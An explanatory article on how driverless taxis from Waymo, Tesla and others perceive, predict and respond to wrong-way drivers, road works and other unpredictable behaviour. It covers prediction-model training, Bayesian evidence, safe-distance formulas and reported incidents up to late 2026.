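# How self-driving cars cope with wrong-way drivers, traffic diversions and other unpredictable human behaviour

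## What a self-driving car does, and what understanding context means

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that steers, brakes and accelerates through traffic without a person at the controls. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, now the largest US operator of driverless taxis. As of December 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities and drive competently in ordinary traffic. They have trouble when something unexpected happens, as Hogan observed in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* shortly after California barred Waymo from its freeways. A road crew may have coned off a lane, an officer may be waving traffic through a red light, or a driver may be coming the wrong way up the street. No map shows these things in advance, and the ordinary rules of the road often do not settle how the car should respond.

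### Driver assistance and driverless operation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the scale of driving automation that most regulators and manufacturers use. It runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road the whole time and remains the driver. Tesla sells a system of this kind to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). At Level 4 the machine does all the driving and also has to cope with its own failures. If it cannot go on, it must bring itself to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, without counting on a passenger to take over. (Level 3 cars drive themselves but may hand control back to a person at short notice. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere a human can, and nobody offers one.)

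A driverless car's automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving. A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather its developer designed it for. Waymo's domain in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles in October 2026. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its areas before it withdrew from freeways nationwide in November.

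A developer can keep its cars out of snow or off roads above a certain speed, but it cannot keep them away from unpredictable human behaviour. A burst water main or a confused driver can appear on any street inside the operating domain, and a Level 4 car cannot rely on anyone inside it to interpret the situation. The nearest substitute is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to a query from the car or suggests a path while the car keeps driving.

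### Who runs driverless services in December 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed two software recalls in November 2026. These are formal notices to the US road safety regulator that a vehicle's software has a safety defect. Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

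Published counts of Waymo's service areas differ. Aguilar Prieto reported 13 in mid-November, citing the company, while Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, had counted 15 metropolitan areas a month earlier. Waymo's own announcements support 15. Quartz (2026) listed eleven areas in July, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the total at 14 cities in September. Las Vegas later became the 15th, and by 21 October Waymo was offering riders there trips to the airport. The lower figure may reflect a different definition of a service area, or of when one counts as open.

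Ridership is easier to measure in California, where operators report to the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. In November, a Waymo spokesperson put the national figure at more than half a million trips a week, roughly what the company had announced in March. However, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that weekly driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million miles.

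For dealing with unpredictable people, the mileage matters more than the ridership. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation about once every 77 years. Waymo's fleet, which drives 6 million miles a week, would meet it about six times a week. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but that together come up regularly for a large fleet.

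Tesla is smaller and growing fast. On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes miles with a human supervisor. Tesla had announced its first million unsupervised miles only on 3 September, as James reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026), so the total probably does include supervised miles, unless the service has grown extraordinarily fast. According to a tracker that relies on crowd-sourced and public data, the fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida. Some are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals.

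When InsideEVs published *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, Amazon's Zoox was running pilot services in Las Vegas and San Francisco and preparing to test in Austin and Miami. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide have run driverless taxis in Chinese cities for several years.

### One second of driving

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 44 feet in one second. In that time, the automated driving system repeats its cycle of work many times.

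Most driverless cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar gives precise three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Perception software then combines their data into a description of the surroundings, typically a set of objects, each with a position, size, speed and label such as "cyclist" or "truck".

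Many systems compare this description with a detailed, premade map of lanes, stop lines and signals. Waymo treats the map as a "prior", an expectation that fresh sensor data can correct. Because the map already shows the permanent layout, the onboard computer can use its processing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

Next comes the prediction model, the part of the software that assigns probabilities to the future paths of other road users. The planner, which chooses the car's own path, then weighs its options against those futures. In textbook form it picks the path *a* with the lowest expected cost,

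$$E[C(a)] = \sum_i p_i \, C(a, f_i)$$

where each $f_i$ is a possible future, $p_i$ its probability, and $C$ a score for how bad the outcome would be.

Suppose a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van and the car could overtake now. The prediction model gives a 10% chance that the cyclist will swing out. The planner assigns overtaking a penalty of 0 if the cyclist stays put and 100 if not, so the expected penalty is 10. Waiting has a penalty of 3 either way, so the car waits. If the chance of a swerve were 1%, the expected penalty for overtaking would be only 1, and the car would go. The numbers are invented, but they show how context can affect the decision by changing the predicted probabilities. If the prediction model leaves out a possible future, that future adds nothing to the expected penalty, however bad it would be.

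Finally, control software turns the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure, and the cycle starts again with newer data.

Developers once built each of these steps as a separate program. An end-to-end network combines them, turning camera images into driving commands, and training adjusts all its parts together. This avoids losing information at hand-designed interfaces between the steps. If the perception program passes on only "pedestrian, four metres, moving left", the planner doesn't receive anything else the camera recorded about that person. Tesla and the London company Wayve have gone furthest towards a single network.

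Waymo's design is only partly end-to-end. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published by Waymo, describes a model whose parts train together and exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that can carry detail for which no label exists. The model also produces explicit objects and road features that engineers and other software can inspect. A separate validation layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo objects to a pure end-to-end design because nobody can easily tell how it reached a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate".

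A check of this kind can reject a path that would hit something or run a red light, but it may allow a path down a road that police have closed if the system has failed to register the closure.

### Three questions about a street scene

When people say that a car does not "understand" a situation, they usually mean that it has failed at contextual inference. Contextual inference means using indirect clues to work out what is going on, which rules apply now and what people will do next. Human drivers do this at a glance and seldom notice doing it.

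Perception software can correctly label a traffic cone standing slightly into the lane and still miss what it means. The cone may mark the edge of a trench, or it may have rolled there from a building site. Clues include whether there are more cones, whether a crew is at work, and whether the car in front drove round the cone without slowing. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire beside a lane that is physically clear, where a car relying on geometry alone would carry on.

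**Which rules apply here and now?** The rules at a junction can change while the road itself stays the same. When traffic lights lose power, California, like many US states, tells drivers to treat the junction as an all-way stop. That rule is not in the car's map, which still shows a junction controlled by lights. If an officer then steps into the junction and directs traffic by hand, the all-way stop no longer applies either.

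Context can help a self-driving car predict what people will do next. For example, a man may be running along the pavement with a bag over his shoulder. If he is out for exercise, he will probably stay on the pavement. If a bus has just pulled in across the street, he may well step off the kerb without looking. His position and speed are the same in both cases, so the car can only tell them apart by taking the bus into account.

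The answers depend on each other. Whether the cone marks a closure determines which lane is legal, and that determines where the other cars will go. An error at the start can therefore give every later step a wrong picture of the scene, even if those steps work correctly.

### Is driving a social skill or a matter of data?

Researchers and companies disagree about what it would take to answer these questions reliably. One side holds that driving is a social activity and rests on common sense that the cars do not have. Nick Chater, a professor of behavioural science at Warwick Business School, and several co-authors make this case in *Negotiating the Traffic*. Verdict quotes Chater describing driving as "an actual process of tacit negotiation with other road users". Two drivers who meet at a narrow gap must agree on who goes first, usually without speaking, and can collide if they don't. Chater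 thought that sensing and reacting to surroundings had improved greatly, but that reading behavioural cues lagged far behind and might prove the "decisive limiting factor". The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued similarly that dealing with people would be the hard part.

Barry Brown and other researchers have studied the problem in video recordings of self-driving cars in traffic. In The Conversation, a team that combined such recordings with experience of designing cars at Nissan argues that the software classifies what it detects but doesn't understand the situation as a person would. For example, it labels someone marching in a demonstration and someone chasing a bus alike as pedestrians. In the team's videos, the cars most often responded to anything unusual by stopping, sometimes just because another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop or a cone was slightly out of place.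 People resolve such moments with a gesture or a glance. The researchers think a car could learn to signal through the gaps it leaves, its speed and position, and how it indicates and stops.

The video clips show how a misunderstanding unfolds, but they are poor evidence of how often one happens, because they come without a record of the miles driven. They are also some years old. The mistakes behind Waymo's November 2026 recalls were of the opposite kind. Cars entered closed freeway lanes, and cars that had stopped for a police officer's hand signal did not stay stopped. A failure to read the situation could produce either kind of mistake.

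The companies hold that experience and better models will close the gap. Waymo describes a "data flywheel" in which software flags poor driving from millions of miles a week, engineers retrain the models on it, and simulation tests the result before release. The company says this lets it work through rare situations systematically. It also uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text that can describe and answer questions about a scene, to interpret things like an officer's gestures. Waymo made that claim in August, three months before the recall over hand signals. The ability may still become dependable, but it was not yet so in November.

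Companies in this camp disagree sharply. Waymo insists on lidar, maps and years of driving with nobody at the wheel, and calls the attempt to upgrade a driver-assistance system to full autonomy a "false summit". Waymo's post does not name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* points out that Tesla is taking this route. Tesla relies on cameras and on the enormous amount of driving its customers record. Wayve argues that one learned model can apply what it has learned in cities where it has never driven.

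The researchers in The Conversation say developers wrongly assume that the number of unusual situations is finite, when real streets will always produce new ones. If they are right, developers can never collect every case. But the companies do not need a hold on every case if their systems can learn from many odd situations to behave sensibly in new ones, as people mostly do. Hogan accepts that driving is social behaviour and still expects the cars to learn it, "Recall by recall", which means some of the lessons will come from mistakes on public roads.

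## Recognising and avoiding a driver on the wrong side of the road

On a two-lane road, cars travelling in opposite directions pass within a couple of metres of each other. Drivers accept this because they expect everyone to keep to the correct side. A driverless car's software has to make the same assumption, or the car would brake for every oncoming vehicle. On the rare occasion when somebody is in the wrong lane, the software must abandon that assumption within a second or two and find a way to avoid a collision.

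The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety counted about 500 deaths a year in wrong-way crashes on divided highways between 2015 and 2018, roughly a third more than in the years before. The wrong-way driver was drunk in more than half of the crashes. If the number has not changed much since, these crashes account for between 1% and 2% of all US road deaths, which TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) puts at 36,640 for 2025. On urban roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, head-on and opposite-direction crashes cause about 9% of deaths, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). That share includes crashes in which a driver only drifted over the centre line for a moment.

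### How a prediction model works

A prediction model takes in a map and a track for each nearby road user. The track records the road user's position, speed and heading at intervals over the past second or two. Many research models receive the map as short lines marking lanes, stop lines and crossings. The model then produces several possible paths for each road user, because road users who have moved in the same way so far may go on to do different things. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a junction in a lane marked for both straight on and left. In *SWIFT* (2026), a typical research design, each predicted path has a probability, and each future position along it has a figure for how uncertain it is.

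Engineers train the model on recorded traffic, where they already know what happened next. A formula called the loss turns each wrong prediction into a penalty, and training adjusts the network to make the total penalty smaller. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, use a loss with three main parts:

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first part, $L_{\text{target}}$, is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the predicted ones. $L_{\text{reg}}$ also grows with distance, but it takes account of the uncertainty the model attached to each position, so a confident miss costs more than a tentative one. $L_{\text{cls}}$ concerns the probabilities. In its usual form it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the path that came closest to the truth. If $p$ was 0.5 the penalty is 0.7, and if $p$ was 1 in 100,000 the penalty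 is 11.5. (The full loss in *SAIL* has further terms that are meant to help with rare cases.)

Researchers then score the trained model on recordings it has not seen. The commonest score is the minimum average displacement error:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k=1,\dots,K} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \hat{c}_t^{(k)} - c_t \right\rVert$$

Here $c_t$ is the road user's actual position at time $t$, $\hat{c}_t^{(k)}$ is its predicted position on the $k$-th path, and $T$ is the number of moments compared. The score uses only the best of the $K$ paths. Minimum final displacement error does the same for the last moment alone. Miss rate is the share of cases in which no path ends close enough to the true end point, usually within 2 metres.

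None of these three scores uses the probabilities. A model that predicts the wrong-way path correctly but gives it a one-in-a-million probability still gets a perfect score, although a planner would almost ignore that path. Some benchmarks therefore add a fourth score, mean average precision, which takes the probabilities into account.

### Why wrong-way paths get little weight

A low probability is right for a car that has shown no sign of crossing the line. If one oncoming car in 100,000 crosses, and nothing distinguishes it beforehand, a probability of 1 in 100,000 gives the smallest average penalty in training. Once the car has crossed, the probability should rise fast, but the training data contain hardly any examples of this, and the model's design may also hold the probability down.

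Many designs tie predictions to lanes because this helps in ordinary traffic. *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2026) adds penalties during training so that the model learns to predict paths that keep to lanes. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) builds in traffic rules as a starting assumption, and the endpoint error of the model's single best guess falls from 9.57 to 9.23 metres. This small average gain is little evidence of how well the model predicts the few drivers who break the rules.

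*Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (Demmler, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to those drivers. The team modified the Motion Transformer, a well-known model that begins each prediction from 64 possible goal points. Originally, these points are common destinations from the training data and are the same in every scene. The team replaced them with points that a vehicle could legally reach within 8 seconds, according to the map, while allowing for speeds up to 15 mph over the limit.

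On 121,930 recorded vehicle paths, the legal goal points reduced the final error by about 20 centimetres where the driver ended up within a metre of the legal network. The advantage shrank between 1 and 1.5 metres, and beyond that the new version did progressively worse than the old one. It failed, for example, to predict the path of a driver who cut across several lanes into oncoming traffic. The team also tried a mixture, weighted three to one towards legal points, which predicted that manoeuvre and was on average more accurate than both other versions up to a deviation of 3 metres.

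The method also has trouble matching wrong-way drivers to the correct lane. To find the legal destinations, the software first matches the vehicle to a lane that is within 5 metres and runs within 45 degrees of the vehicle's heading. A wrong-way driver's heading is about 180 degrees from the direction of the lane they are in, so that lane doesn't fit. On a two-lane road, the nearest lane that fits would probably be the one the driver should be in, and the software would place the goal points there. On a freeway with a wide median, no lane would fit, and the software would fall back on the general points, which at least allow for a car that continues the wrong way.

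Demmler and colleagues defend the low weight given to illegal paths. They argue that if the main model predicted extreme manoeuvres that did not happen, the car would brake or swerve unnecessarily, creating risks for passengers and the traffic behind. They suggest handling illegal manoeuvres in a separate module. That seems sensible, but the module would still have to detect when a particular driver has stopped following the rules.

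The map may also be wrong. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) points out that prediction models usually account for uncertainty about drivers but not about the map. If sensor noise makes a straight lane appear curved on the map, the model will predict with high confidence that the oncoming car is about to turn.

### How well models predict rare behaviour

Published tests rarely single out wrong-way driving, so the evidence comes from broader groups of unusual behaviour. Rao and colleagues sorted cases from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, by how hard they were to predict. For the hardest 1%, the best of the 25 paths their model predicted was still 1.58 metres from the actual position after 2 seconds, nearly half a lane, compared with 0.19 metres for ordinary cases. The next-best model was off by 2.22 metres on the hardest cases, so methods are improving, but on ordinary cases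 the new model's average error was slightly larger than one older method's (0.16 metres against 0.14).

In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) tested prediction in unfamiliar situations rather than difficult ones. They described each recorded situation by what the vehicle was doing and what the traffic around it was doing, and kept some combinations out of the training data. Prediction error rose by 5.0% when both parts were familiar and only the combination was new, and by 14.7% when at least one part was entirely new. Changes to the model cut these increases to 2.8% and 11.5%. A car approaching head-on in one's own lane is closer to the second case, where the changes removed a smaller share of the added error.

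Another approach is to generate examples of rare cases. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) finds road users whose movements a model predicts badly, generates new scenes with similar behaviour and trains the model on them. This halved one measure of extreme errors. Repeating the original rare recordings worked less well because the model learned irrelevant details of those scenes.

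These are all research models, and commercial systems may do better. The results suggest that a car should not rely on predicting a wrong-way driver in advance, and that it also has to change its estimate quickly when the evidence arrives.

### How quickly the evidence adds up

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. In its simplest form it works with odds. One multiplies the odds before the observation by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the belief is true than if it is false:

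$$\text{odds after } n \text{ observations} = \text{prior odds} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that one oncoming car in 100,000 is in our lane. A sensor reading then places an oncoming car left of the centre line, on our side. If such a reading is ten times as likely when the car is there as when it is not, this single reading raises the probability that the car is in our lane to about one in 10,000.

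| Independent observations | Odds that the car is in our lane | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 7 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Five observations bring the odds to even, and seven bring near certainty. A camera that takes ten pictures a second supplies seven in 0.7 seconds, so even a very sceptical starting point seems at first to do little harm.

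Successive video frames are not independent, though, because whatever misled the software in the first frame will probably still be there in the next. Suppose that for one oncoming car in 10,000, the self-driving car's estimate of its own position on the map is a couple of metres out, so the oncoming car appears to be in its lane in every frame. That error would be ten times as common as a real wrong-way driver and would produce the same readings. The probability of a real wrong-way driver could then never rise above 1 in 11, or about 9%, however many frames the camera took.

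Evidence with a different source of error can settle the matter, but more frames of the same kind will not. Radar may help if the camera is at fault, but not if the position on the map is wrong, since the software places the radar reading on the same map. In that case, a better clue is the other vehicle's bearing, which can be measured without a map. If both vehicles are moving in straight lines and the other one stays at the same bearing while it appears to grow larger, they are on a collision course, wherever the lanes are. Other drivers swerving out of the way would be another clue.

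A planner can also act without near certainty. Suppose a head-on crash has a penalty of 10,000 and slowing down has a penalty of 5. If the planner weights penalties by probability, as in the earlier cyclist example, slowing is worthwhile once the probability passes 1 in 2,000, which happens at the second observation in the table. Swerving off the road has a much higher penalty and needs stronger evidence, so a well-designed car would start with mild precautions and take drastic ones only if the evidence grew.

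### Five seconds at freeway speed

Two cars driving towards each other, each travelling at 65 mph, close the distance between them at about 58 metres a second. If one detects the other at 300 metres, it has roughly 5 seconds to avoid a collision, which is too little time for a remote assistant to do anything useful.

Braking alone does not prevent the collision. Suppose the car takes one second to recognise the danger, during which the gap between the vehicles shrinks by 58 metres. It then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, and stops after another 4 seconds and 60 metres. While it brakes, the wrong-way driver, who hasn't slowed, covers 120 metres. That driver is now about 60 metres away and hits the car 2 seconds later at 65 mph. Stopping is still well worthwhile because it halves the collision speed, but people die in crashes at 65 mph.

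The car has to get out of the lane. Moving sideways by one lane width, about 3.5 metres, takes around 2.6 seconds at a moderate sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. A sharper swerve is quicker but carries more risk of losing control. The car has time to move over if the other car is 300 metres away and the next lane or the shoulder is free. If a bend or the crest of a hill hides the other car until it is 150 metres away, the two cars will meet in only 2.6 seconds, so the swerve must start at once.

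Cars travel more slowly on city streets, but a wrong-way driver may come into view at close range. Two cars approaching each other at 30 mph close at 27 metres a second, and a car that pulls out round a parked lorry may be only 50 metres away when it becomes visible. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in November, so most of its encounters with wrong-way drivers should now be on city streets.

### Safe distances and foreseeable behaviour

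Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formulas for deciding when a driverless car is in danger and what it must then do. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published it in 2017. For two cars driving towards each other, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \frac{v_1 + v_{1,\rho}}{2}\,\rho + \frac{v_{1,\rho}^2}{2\,a_{\text{brake,correct}}} + \frac{|v_2| + v_{2,\rho}}{2}\,\rho + \frac{v_{2,\rho}^2}{2\,a_{\text{brake}}}$$

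Car 1 is in its correct lane, and car 2 is coming the wrong way. Their initial speeds are $v_1$ and $|v_2|$. The formula assumes the worst case, in which both cars accelerate towards each other at the maximum rate $a_{\text{accel}}$ throughout the response time $\rho$, reaching speeds $v_{1,\rho} = v_1 + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}}$ and $v_{2,\rho} = |v_2| + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}}$. Both then brake to a stop, car 1 at the rate $a_{\text{brake,correct}}$ and car 2 at the rate $a_{\text{brake}}$. The first two terms give the total distance car 1 covers, and the last two give the distance for car 2. The driver in the correct lane may brake more gently, so $a_{\text{brake,correct}}$ is the smaller rate.

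Consider two cars approaching each other at 65 mph. Each accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a half-second response time, then one brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the other at 6. The safe distance between them is about 218 metres. Once the gap is shorter than that, the car in the correct lane must start to brake.

The formula's weakness is its last term, which assumes that the wrong-way driver will brake. Many wrong-way drivers are drunk and may not have noticed anything. If car 2 never brakes, car 1 can't make itself safe just by stopping in its lane, however far apart the cars are at first. The formula is therefore better for assigning blame than for protecting passengers. To protect them, the framework has a separate rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

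IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out which assumptions formulas like this one must make about other people's movement in common traffic situations. A safety model must assume limits on features such as their top speed, acceleration, braking and response time, but the standard leaves the numbers to developers and regulators. The limits have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning roughly what is physically possible and either known or likely to happen on real roads.

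This deliberately leaves out some things that could happen. A car that allowed for any oncoming driver to swerve at the last moment could never use a two-lane road. Wrong-way driving is foreseeable in general, given the deaths it causes every year. But the standard doesn't specify when the car should stop assuming that a particular driver will keep to the rules, so the developer has to decide.

### Comparison with a human driver

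Human drivers face the same choice. In a driving simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car suddenly steered into the participant's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. When the angle was steep, most participants escaped by steering behind the other car, towards the opposite lane. When it was shallow, they typically passed the car on the shoulder side. At the medium angle, the car headed straight at them and most crashed, although they had just as much time. Participants reacted slowly in all three cases, about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to swerve.

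Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Waymo and Delft University of Technology built a computer model that reproduces these results (*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, 2026). The simulated driver predicts many possible paths for the other car and treats those that break traffic norms as less likely. If the other car has already broken a norm, the model partly lifts this bias, so paths on which the car continues to break it become plausible. Meanwhile, the simulated driver accumulates "surprise", a measure of how badly its current plan fits what is happening, and makes a new plan when the total passes a threshold.

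In the medium case, the simulated driver crashed in 82% of runs. Schumann and colleagues attribute this partly to its uncertainty about where the other car would go and partly to its continued expectation that the car would return to its own lane. In one run it braked and steered slightly towards the shoulder, which would have been a good choice if the other driver had gone back. Prediction models that depend on the map make much the same mistake. When the team let the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, the crash rate fell, but only to 52%. A car's computer can compare far more plans than a person under time pressure, which is one reason to expect it to do better.

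Waymo (2026) calls its version of this model the Reference Driver and uses it as a benchmark for its own software. The announcement gives no results for Waymo's cars, but there are results for an earlier benchmark, which models a sober driver who is watching the danger. Waymo (2022) says the company first replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation with its software driving. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo then compared the software with the model driver in the role of the person who has to react to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the crashes and the model driver 62.5%. The set was small, so the difference is only a crash or two, and it included several types of crash besides head-on ones.

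An independent test gave a much worse result for a different system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, free driving software that many universities use, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. In 51 cases, each run three times, an oncoming vehicle strayed into the car's lane, and Autoware crashed in 71% of the runs. Autoware never crashed in the tests where a vehicle travelling in the same direction encroached on its lane.

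The researchers gave the software the exact position of every vehicle, so the fault behind these crashes must lie in prediction, planning or control rather than perception. In other tests, Autoware did not yield to an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. Yielding this late would be very dangerous with oncoming traffic, though Liu and colleagues do not say that it caused the crashes.

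Autoware is research software, and its developers do not run a taxi service with it. The team also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving in ten cases on the real track, in which a dummy car turned left across its path or a dummy child crossed the road. The Tesla passed all ten, but none involved a vehicle coming head-on in its lane.

### Encounters on real roads

Waymo has released footage of a 2024 case in which one of its taxis avoided a vehicle heading directly for it. Davies, writing for the Australian site CarExpert, described how the taxi swerved off the road, flashed its lights and kept control on the unpaved ground. In May 2026 the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, posted a video from the 10 Freeway in Los Angeles. 6abc's *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* (2026) describes how a car went out of control, struck a wall and came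 to rest in front of a Waymo, which steered round it. Nobody was driving the wrong way in that case, but the taxi had to make the same kind of manoeuvre at freeway speed.

These videos prove that the cars can recognise and avoid a wrong-way driver. They don't show how often the cars succeed, because a company has little reason to publicise its failures.

Waymo's 2020 report, which covers 6.1 million miles, nearly all with a trained operator on board, is more revealing because it includes a failure, at least in simulation. Late one night, another car came towards a Waymo in the Waymo's lane. Engineers later simulated what the software would have done without the operator. It would have detected the other car, braked fully and stopped in its lane, where the other car would have hit it at 29 mph, hard enough to set off the airbags. The engineers assumed that the other driver, who was probably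 drunk or exhausted, would have carried straight on.

Three years earlier, a robotics researcher had anticipated a similar situation in the World Economic Forum's *Why self-driving cars must become the ultimate defensive drivers*. The researcher feared that a self-driving car might stop and wait if a truck came towards it the wrong way, and thought a human driver would break a minor rule to get clear. The 2024 footage suggests that Waymo's software can now do the same, at least sometimes.

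The 2020 report also gives a very rough idea of frequency: one such event in 6.1 million miles, about the distance the fleet now drives every week. A rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low, and the report leaves out encounters that would have ended without contact. Still, Waymo's cars probably meet a driver on the wrong side many times a year.

### Driverless cars on the wrong side

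A driverless car must be able to cross the centre line, because it has to do so to pass a parked van and may have to do so to avoid a crash. This also means it can end up facing oncoming traffic by mistake, as Waymo's cars have done repeatedly.

Some of the cases began with a turn. On Friday 23 August 2024, two recent Arizona State University graduates met a Waymo coming towards them near the campus in Tempe. *Self-driving car filmed driving the wrong way down Tempe road* (Buono, 2024) places the incident near Rural Road and Lemon Street. The women told ABC13 that the car had entered their lane after a turn and kept going, and that they got out of its way. One of them said that the passenger inside the Waymo "couldn't do anything" (*Women scream as self-driving Waymo car heads into oncoming traffic toward them*, KAIT, 2024).

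A similar mistake in Austin, Texas, in the autumn of 2026 involved two companies' taxis. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) reports that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and came up against a driverless Tesla. The Tesla was stuck between that Waymo and a second one.

In other cases it is harder to tell how the car ended up on the wrong side. A Waymo drove the wrong way along a frontage road beside Interstate 35 in Austin, apparently in December 2025, and oncoming drivers stopped for it. The car signalled one way, turned the other and pulled into a petrol station, according to Landymore's *Waymo Spotted Driving Wrong Way Down Busy Street*. Waymo said it took such situations seriously and was committed to learning from them, but gave no cause. In June 2026, in heavy World Cup traffic in Inglewood, California, a driver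 filmed a Waymo to the left of the double yellow line. The car then cut in front of the driver to get back into its lane, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026).

Waymo did explain a case in San Francisco in 2024. It said that its car had recognised a risk to a person who had fallen in the right-hand lane, had carefully moved into the free oncoming lane to pass, and had then stayed there "longer than necessary". Heise's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* describes a video that fits this account poorly. The car crossed a solid line to overtake a whole group of people on electric scooters and unicycles. It stayed in the oncoming lane for almost two blocks, about 30 seconds, while several cars came towards it. One of the unicycle riders eventually moved in front of it and seemed to be trying to steer it back to the correct side.

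Both versions may be partly true. Passing one person on the ground takes a few seconds, but overtaking a group moving in the same direction takes much longer. If the software began the manoeuvre to pass the person and continued even when the car was overtaking the group, the result would look like the video. Waymo called the incident a one-off.

On 19 June 2024, a police officer in Phoenix pulled over a driverless Waymo car that had veered into oncoming traffic near Seventh Avenue and Osborn Road, McKay reports in *Phoenix Police Pull Over Waymo Vehicle for Wrong-Way Driving*. The car had also run a red light, and it stopped only in a car park, where the police were able to reach Waymo's support staff. No other driver had broken a rule. The heise article *Wrong-way driver* attributes the episode to construction signs, which led the car to misjudge several things at once.

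## Closed lanes, construction zones and diversions

Road works can change which side of the road cars should drive on. A crew that digs up the northbound lane may send northbound traffic into the southbound lane, and a car that follows its map will be in the wrong lane. Engineers use the term temporary traffic control for the cones, signs, flares, vehicles and people that temporarily change the normal rules of a road.

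Waymo's freeway service stopped in 2026 after its cars drove into closed lanes in freeway construction zones in April and May. The service resumed after a software update, but the cars made the same mistake again in October and November.

### Recognising a closure

Waymo (2023) wrote that it was preparing its cars for cones "that come in all colors and sizes", handheld signs, and road works without the proper signs. The software has to detect each cone and then group the cones into a boundary. Grouping is the harder step, and it is harder on a freeway than on a city street.

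To close a freeway lane, a US crew sets out a taper, a slanting line of cones that moves traffic sideways. Under federal guidance, the taper for a 12-foot lane at 65 mph is 780 feet long, with a cone about every 65 feet, so each cone stands only about a foot further into the lane than the one before. Beyond the taper, where the line runs straight, the cones may be 130 feet apart. A car is about 15 feet long, so software that checks only for solid obstacles will find many gaps it could drive through.

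One simple way to close these openings is to treat two cones as part of the same barrier if they are less than a certain distance apart. A limit of 60 feet would work on a 25 mph street, where the guidance allows up to 50 feet between cones, but on a freeway it would not connect any of the cones. A limit of 140 feet would suit the freeway, but in a city it might join stray cones from two building sites into a barrier that does not exist. A learned model can adjust for the type of road if its training data include enough closures on each type. It also has to handle a knocked-over cone, which doubles the gap between the cones still standing.

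A self-driving car can also confirm a closure from warning signs, a trailer with a flashing arrow, parked work vehicles, or drivers ahead all merging the same way, before the line of cones is clear. These early clues matter because a car at 65 mph passes the whole taper in about 8 seconds.

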